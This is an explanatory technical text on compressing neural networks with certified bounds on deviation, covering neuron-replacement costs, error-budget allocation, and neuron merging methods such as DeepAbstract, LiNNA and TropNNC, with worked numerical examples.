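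Without the difference zonotope, VeryDiff still proved 73, so most of its advantage over α,β-CROWN did not come from the zonotope. The zonotope mainly saved time. One proof at δ = 0.9 took 300 seconds with it, but without it VeryDiff had covered only 19% of the domain after ten minutes. The zonotope helped more on rice-grain classifiers that had been pruned but not retrained, where it raised the number of proofs from 200 to 236. Those networks are closer to Lahav and Katz's case, where the weights stay the same.

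A high threshold makes a proof easier partly because it excludes more inputs, and a threshold close to 1 may exclude almost all of them. The guarantee also depends on the original network's confidence, which can be high even when its answer is wrong. Teuber and colleagues accept this because the user already trusts the original network.

A further relaxation counts a disagreement only if both networks are confident. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, introduced this condition for comparing a single network's answers to two slightly different inputs. They found that requiring confidence in only one of the answers could be too strict even for networks that seemed secure.

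For a simplified network, this halves the lead needed. Let t be the lead that the confidence δ guarantees. If the original confidently chooses k and the simplified network confidently chooses j, k's lead over j must have fallen by at least 2t, from at least t to at most −t. Errors of at most E on each output can lower the lead by no more than 2E, so this disagreement is impossible when t is greater than E. With E = 0.5, the confidence threshold falls from 0.73 to about 0.62. But when the simplified network's confidence is low, the system needs another way to decide, such as running the original or asking a person.

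## Choosing which neurons to replace, and with what

Suppose a user wants to simplify a network and will accept a certified deviation of at most 1. Replacing a stable neuron with the function it already computes adds nothing to the deviation. Other replacements usually add to it, so the task is to replace as many neurons as possible while keeping the certified deviation at or below 1.

Lahav and Katz replace neurons in order of increasing local error and stop when the error bound reaches the budget. This order doesn't account for how much the later layers scale each error. Suppose the budget is 1, one neuron has a local error of 0.01 that the later layers can multiply by 100, and ten others have local errors of 0.1 that reach the output unchanged. Replacing the neuron with the smallest local error first uses the whole budget, although all ten others could have been replaced instead. A threshold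 of 0.01 on the local error would also rule out those ten.

### A price for every neuron

The right measure of a replacement is how much it adds to the unrolled bound from the section on adding up errors. That bound limits the deviation to a sum of terms S_v·ε_v, where ε_v is the local error from replacing neuron v and S_v is the largest factor by which the later layers can multiply that error.

One backward pass through the network gives all the multipliers for an output. Set S = 1 at that output and 0 at the others, then work toward the inputs with

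S_v = Σ |w_uv|·a_u·S_u,

where the sum covers every neuron u that v feeds, w_uv is the weight from v to u, and a_u is the slope of u's replacement function (or 1 if u keeps its ReLU or is an output). For an aircraft network this takes fewer than 13,000 multiplications per output.

In the small network from the earlier sections, the best lines for the three first-layer neurons have these costs:

| Neuron | Local error | Multiplier S | Cost |
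|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.0475 | 2 | 0.095 |
| z₂ | 0.09 | 3 | 0.27 |
| z₃ | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

With a budget of 0.35, smallest-first replaces z₁ and then stops, because adding z₂ would raise the bound to 0.365. Choosing neurons by how much they add to the bound replaces z₁ and z₃, for a total of 0.345, although z₃ has by far the largest local error.

If each neuron's contribution to the error bound is fixed and the user only wants to remove as many neurons as possible, removing those with the smallest contributions first is optimal, because any other set of the same size contributes at least as much in total. These contributions don't depend on the arbitrary scale that affects the threshold test, because rescaling a neuron changes its local error and its multiplier by reciprocal factors.

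Replacing as many neurons as possible does not always save the most weights. The number of weights that folding saves depends on which other neurons in the layer are also replaced, so choosing neurons in order of increasing error bound can miss the best combination. Having several outputs complicates the choice, because each neuron has a separate error bound for each output. If all the outputs have the same error tolerance, ranking neurons by their largest bound is a reasonable start.

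Because the bound is loose, these multipliers can overstate how much a neuron's local error affects the output. In this network, tracking errors symbolically lets the two paths from z₁ cancel, which gives z₁ a multiplier of 0. A user who tracks errors this way would therefore replace z₁ first, however large its local error.

### Why prices change

Replacing a neuron can change the multipliers of the neurons before it, because the slope a_u appears in their formula. Replacing a late neuron's ReLU with a best line of slope 0.1 shrinks the errors that pass through that neuron to a tenth of their size, and replacing it with a constant removes them. Replacing an early neuron does not change the multipliers of later neurons.

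For example, q₁ in the small network ranges over [0, 1.7]. Replacing it with the constant 0.85 lowers the multiplier of z₂ from 3 to 1, because only the path through q₂ remains. The replacement isn't worthwhile here, since it adds an error of up to 0.85 and reduces the error from z₂ by only 0.18.

If all slopes lie between 0 and 1, replacing neurons never raises the multipliers. A set of neurons whose error contributions fit within the tolerance under the initial multipliers therefore still fits after all the replacements, often with some tolerance left over. The user can then recompute the contributions, use the remaining tolerance to replace more neurons, and repeat.

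A replacement can lower the total bound if it discards more incoming error than it adds. Stopping the first time the bound reaches the budget may therefore be premature, because the next replacement might lower the bound.

### Dividing an error budget among curved functions

*Optimal Abstractions for Verifying Properties of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs)* (Schwartz, Nagesh et al., 2026) uses a weighted sum of this kind to divide an error budget across a whole network. A KAN learns its activation functions, which are usually smooth curves. The method replaces each curve with connected straight pieces so that a mixed-integer solver can prove bounds on the network's outputs. More pieces follow the curve more closely, but each one adds a binary variable to the solver's problem, so the method looks for the smallest total number of pieces that keeps the error bound within the budget.

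For each curve, they first build a table of the smallest error achievable with one piece, two pieces and so on, using a method that Bellman published in 1961. They then multiply these errors by the curve's multiplier to get costs, and choose one row from each table. Suppose two curves f and g have the same table, but errors at f count five times as much:

| Pieces | Error | Cost at f | Cost at g |
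|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

If the error can be at most 1, the best choice is two pieces for f and one for g, which gives an error of 0.9. Giving both curves the same number of pieces would take four pieces instead of three.

This is a version of the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Schwartz and colleagues prove that its yes-or-no version is NP-complete, but it is manageable when the errors are whole multiples of a small unit. Their program processes the curves one at a time, recording the fewest pieces needed for each remaining error budget. Its running time is proportional to the number of curves, the number of rows per table and the number of units in the budget. In practice, the errors are rarely whole multiples of the unit, so a certificate requires rounding them up.

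The multipliers stay fixed during the search because they are computed from the steepest slope of each original curve, which doesn't depend on the number of pieces. In a ReLU network, treating every neuron as having slope 1 likewise gives fixed multipliers that are valid for all replacements with slopes from 0 to 1. Each neuron's table then has rows for keeping the ReLU, replacing it with the best line, or replacing it with a constant. The value of a row can be the computation it saves.

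In tests on 65 networks, the optimised division gave tighter output ranges than an equal number of pieces per curve in 59 cases, the same in two and looser ones in four. The gains were small. Averaged over each of the eight tasks, the ranges were at most about 5% narrower, and the calculation took between about 2 and 18 times as long. (The width of an output range includes the network's own variation, so the reduction in approximation error may be larger than these percentages suggest.)

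In a later version of the work, Schwartz and colleagues instead fix the total number of pieces and minimise the error bound. With an average of five pieces per curve and the smaller of two input domains, the optimised division gave a tighter output range on 10 of 13 networks and a looser one on two. The range narrowed from 0.715 to 0.511 for a weather-forecasting network, but widened from 0.748 to 0.792 for a network that predicts a knee angle. A lower error bound doesn't guarantee a tighter range, because the multipliers describe the worst case. They argue that the relative sizes of the multipliers matter more than their absolute values when choosing where to allocate pieces. This suggests that even a loose bound can rank neurons usefully, although a certificate still requires a tight one.

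### When a constant beats the best line

The best-fitting line minimises the local error, but it also passes on part of the error that reaches the neuron, whereas a constant function passes on none.

Suppose a neuron has a range of [−1, 0.2] and an incoming error of up to 2 in either direction. The best line has a slope of 0.2/1.2, or about 0.167, and a local error of about 0.083, so its output error can reach 0.167 × 2 + 0.083, or about 0.42. The zero function outputs 0 whatever it receives, and the original neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.2, so the error is at most 0.2. A constant of 0.1, the midpoint of that output range, has an error of at most 0.1.

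| Incoming error, either way | ReLU kept | Best line | Zero | Constant 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.417 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

To find the best slope in general, let the incoming error be at most A in both directions. A line with slope a between 0 and 1 and the best intercept has a total error of

aA + ½·max(−al, (1 − a)u).

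Between a = 0 and the best line's slope, the second term in the maximum is larger, so the total is u/2 + a(A − u/2). This falls as a increases if A < u/2 and rises if A > u/2. Beyond the best line's slope, the total always rises. The best choice is therefore the best line when A is below u/2 and the constant u/2 when A is above it. Zero is simpler but less accurate than the constant, and it beats the best line when A is more than u − l/2 (0.7 in the example).

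The threshold u/2 is also the point where replacing the neuron with a constant starts to give a smaller certified error than keeping its ReLU. (The refined limits from the section on looseness cap how far a kept ReLU's output can fall, but here it could still rise by 2.) So when the certified errors in a layer are large, the rule tends to select constants for many of its neurons.

This is true of the bound but may not be true of the network. If the rule estimates the incoming error as 2 when it is really 0.01, keeping the ReLU is more accurate. It is worth trying to tighten the estimate with symbolic errors or differential verification before deleting such neurons.

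The same reasoning gives a quick check on any certificate. If an output of the original network ranges over an interval of width R, a network that always outputs the midpoint deviates by at most R/2, so a certified deviation larger than R/2 is worse than a constant would achieve.

The small network fails this check. Its output ranges over [−1, 0], so the constant −0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. With the identity for z₁, zero for z₂ and the best line for z₃, the simplified output was 0.5x − 0.25, which is off by up to 0.85. Using the best line for each of the three neurons gives 0.2x − 0.28, which is off by up to 0.52. The best line for the output as a whole is 0.2x − 0.4, with an error of up to 0.4. Choosing the best line for each neuron separately therefore gives the right slope but an intercept that is 0.12 too high. Subtracting 0.12 from the output's bias would fix this without making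 the network larger. The same adjustment can centre a lopsided certified deviation on zero. For example, lowering the bias by 0.3 changes [−0.35, 0.95] to [−0.65, 0.65].

### Replacing a neuron with a similar one

Replacing a neuron with zero, a constant or a linear function works well only if the neuron is nearly stable or has little influence. A neuron that switches often and has a large influence may still be redundant if another neuron in its layer computes almost the same function.

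For example, let z = 2x₁ + x₂ and z′ = 2.1x₁ + 0.9x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Both neurons range over [−3, 3], so the best line for either has a local error of 0.75. But |z′ − z| = |0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂| is at most 0.2, and a ReLU can't increase a difference, so the neurons' outputs also differ by at most 0.2. The user can delete the second neuron and add its outgoing weights to those of the first. Merging them this way needs no direct connections between distant layers, so it saves as many weights as replacing the neuron with zero.

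*DeepAbstract* runs a set of inputs through the network and records each neuron's outputs. It then uses k-means clustering to group neurons in the same layer with similar outputs across these inputs. It keeps the neuron nearest the centre of each group and gives it the summed outgoing weights of the whole group. It chooses the number of groups in each layer through a search that keeps test accuracy above a chosen level.

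The error bound has the same form as the layer-by-layer rule:

|err⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾| ≤ |W⁽ˡ⁾err⁽ˡ⁾| + ε⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾.

Here err⁽ˡ⁾ lists the errors in layer l, W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the weights into the next layer, and ε is the distance between each neuron's list and that of the neuron that replaces it. If err contains error bounds instead of signed errors, the formula needs the absolute values of the weights. Otherwise, bounds of 0.1 and 0.2 with weights of 1 and −2 would partly cancel and give 0.3, when the true error can reach 0.5.

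This bound covers only the inputs in the data set. It can also be unnecessarily loose for them, because ε is a Euclidean distance and grows with the number of inputs. If two neurons differ by 0.01 on each of 10,000 inputs, ε is 1, although the bound would still hold with the largest single difference, 0.01, in its place.

*DeepAbstract* reports removing 5.7% of the neurons from MNIST networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, 13.3% with 100 neurons per layer and 61.7% with 1,000, while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy. Wide networks contain more near-duplicate neurons. The paper gives no results for the aircraft networks, partly because their training data are hard to obtain and partly because they are already compact.

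Another experiment tested whether robustness proofs could be transferred from the smaller network back to the original, which had six hidden layers of 300 neurons. The DeepPoly verifier proved the original robust on 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes.

| Neurons removed | Images with a transferred proof | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 14.7% | 195 | 36 minutes |
| 15.3% | 190 | 36 minutes |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 minutes |
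| 19.4% | 0 | 34 minutes |

At 19.4%, DeepPoly could still prove the smaller network robust for 196 images, but the accumulated error allowance had become too large for those proofs to imply anything about the original network.

Even for the successful transfers, the proof has a gap because it assumes that ε bounds the difference between two neurons for every slightly altered image, but ε comes only from the sampled inputs. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both output 0 at x = 0, so sampling only that point gives ε = 0, but at x = 0.1 they output 0.1 and 0.

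A solver can close this gap by minimising and maximising the difference between the two neurons' outputs over the whole input domain. This takes two queries, as finding a neuron's range does. The sampled data then serve only to identify candidates for merging, and the solver proves a bound on the error.

### Replacing a neuron with a combination of others

Clustering misses a neuron whose output is always twice another's, or the sum of two others. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* presents LiNNA, a tool that replaces a neuron with a weighted sum of neurons from the same layer. LiNNA keeps the neurons whose outputs vary most over a set of sample inputs and finds the coefficients for the others by least squares. If a neuron's output is about 2h₁ − h₂, LiNNA deletes the neuron, adds twice its outgoing weights to those of h₁, and subtracts its outgoing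 weights from those of h₂.

For a network with L layers, counting the input and output layers, the error bound is

b(1 − a^(L−1))/(1 − a), with a = λ(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ‖W‖ε.

Here λ is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for a ReLU), ‖W‖ is the largest norm of any layer's weight matrix, ε is the largest gap between a removed neuron and its weighted sum, and η limits how much the replacements change the weights. The formula adds the errors from all layers as if each layer were the worst one. For a network as deep as the aircraft networks (L = 8), with a weight norm of 3 and η close to 0, the formula gives an output error of about 3.3 for a gap of 0.001.

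Like the clustering bound, this one holds only for inputs where the gap is at most ε, and LiNNA measures the gap on samples. The paper calls the bound not yet very practical, but finds that errors were mostly much smaller on new data than on the data used to build the smaller network.

LiNNA removed about 80% of the neurons from MNIST networks with 400 or more neurons without a significant loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy began to fall after fewer neurons had been removed. On a network with three layers of 100 neurons, LiNNA was more accurate than *DeepAbstract* at every level of reduction. Its fast version took 2 to 3 seconds on networks where clustering took 3 to 40 minutes.

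These percentages are much higher than the 4.9% that Lahav and Katz removed from the aircraft networks, but they come from larger networks on a different task, and the limit on removal was test accuracy rather than a certified deviation.

With a solver to prove the gap ε over the whole domain, all these replacements fit into one calculation, and the user can choose the cheapest for each neuron. In the table, each E is the larger of a neuron's lower and upper errors:

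| Replacement | Limit on the output error |
|---|---|
| Zero | u |
| Constant u/2 | u/2 |
| Best line | ε + a·E_in |
| Another neuron r | ε + E_r |
| Weighted sum of neurons j | ε + Σ \|αⱼ\|·Eⱼ |

Here E_in is the incoming error, and E_r and Eⱼ are the output errors of the neurons that replace the deleted one. Large coefficients αⱼ can give a weighted sum a large error bound even if ε is tiny, because they multiply the errors those neurons already have. Least squares doesn't penalise large coefficients, so a certified version should add a penalty for them.

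LiNNA can also restore neurons it has removed. In the paper's experiments, removing too many neurons and then restoring the most useful ones worked better than removing only enough to reach the same size. A certified version could replace neurons until the bound exceeds the allowed error, then restore whichever neuron lowers the bound most. Because a replacement's effect on the bound depends on which other neurons are replaced, this may find sets that adding one neuron at a time would miss.

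### Bounds from the weights alone

Some bounds for similar neurons need no solver and don't depend on a choice of sample inputs. Suppose two neurons' biases differ by at most δ, as do their weights from each neuron in the previous layer. If that layer's outputs are nonnegative and never add up to more than T, the two neurons' outputs differ by at most δ(T + 1). However, merging by similar weights was less effective in the LiNNA experiments, where it removed up to 55% of the neurons from the networks that LiNNA could reduce by 80%.

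Tropical geometry, the basis of the compression method TropNNC, gives another bound of this sort. If a neuron feeds an output through a positive weight c, it contributes c·ReLU(w·x + b) and can be represented by the vector (cw, cb). Scaling each neuron's vector by any factor from 0 to 1 and adding the results gives a set of points called a zonotope, which determines the neurons' total contribution. Compressing the layer replaces this zonotope with a simpler one. If every point of each zonotope is within distance H of the other zonotope, the contribution changes by at most H·√(‖x‖² + 1). Neurons with negative outgoing weights need a second pair of zonotopes.

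For example, ReLU(2x) can replace ReLU(x + 0.1) + ReLU(x − 0.1) for x between −1 and 1. The two arrows are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the merged arrow is (2, 0), and H is 0.1. The bound is therefore 0.1·√2, or about 0.14, while the largest actual error is 0.1, at x = 0. Replacing only one of the two neurons with its best line would cause an error of up to about 0.25.
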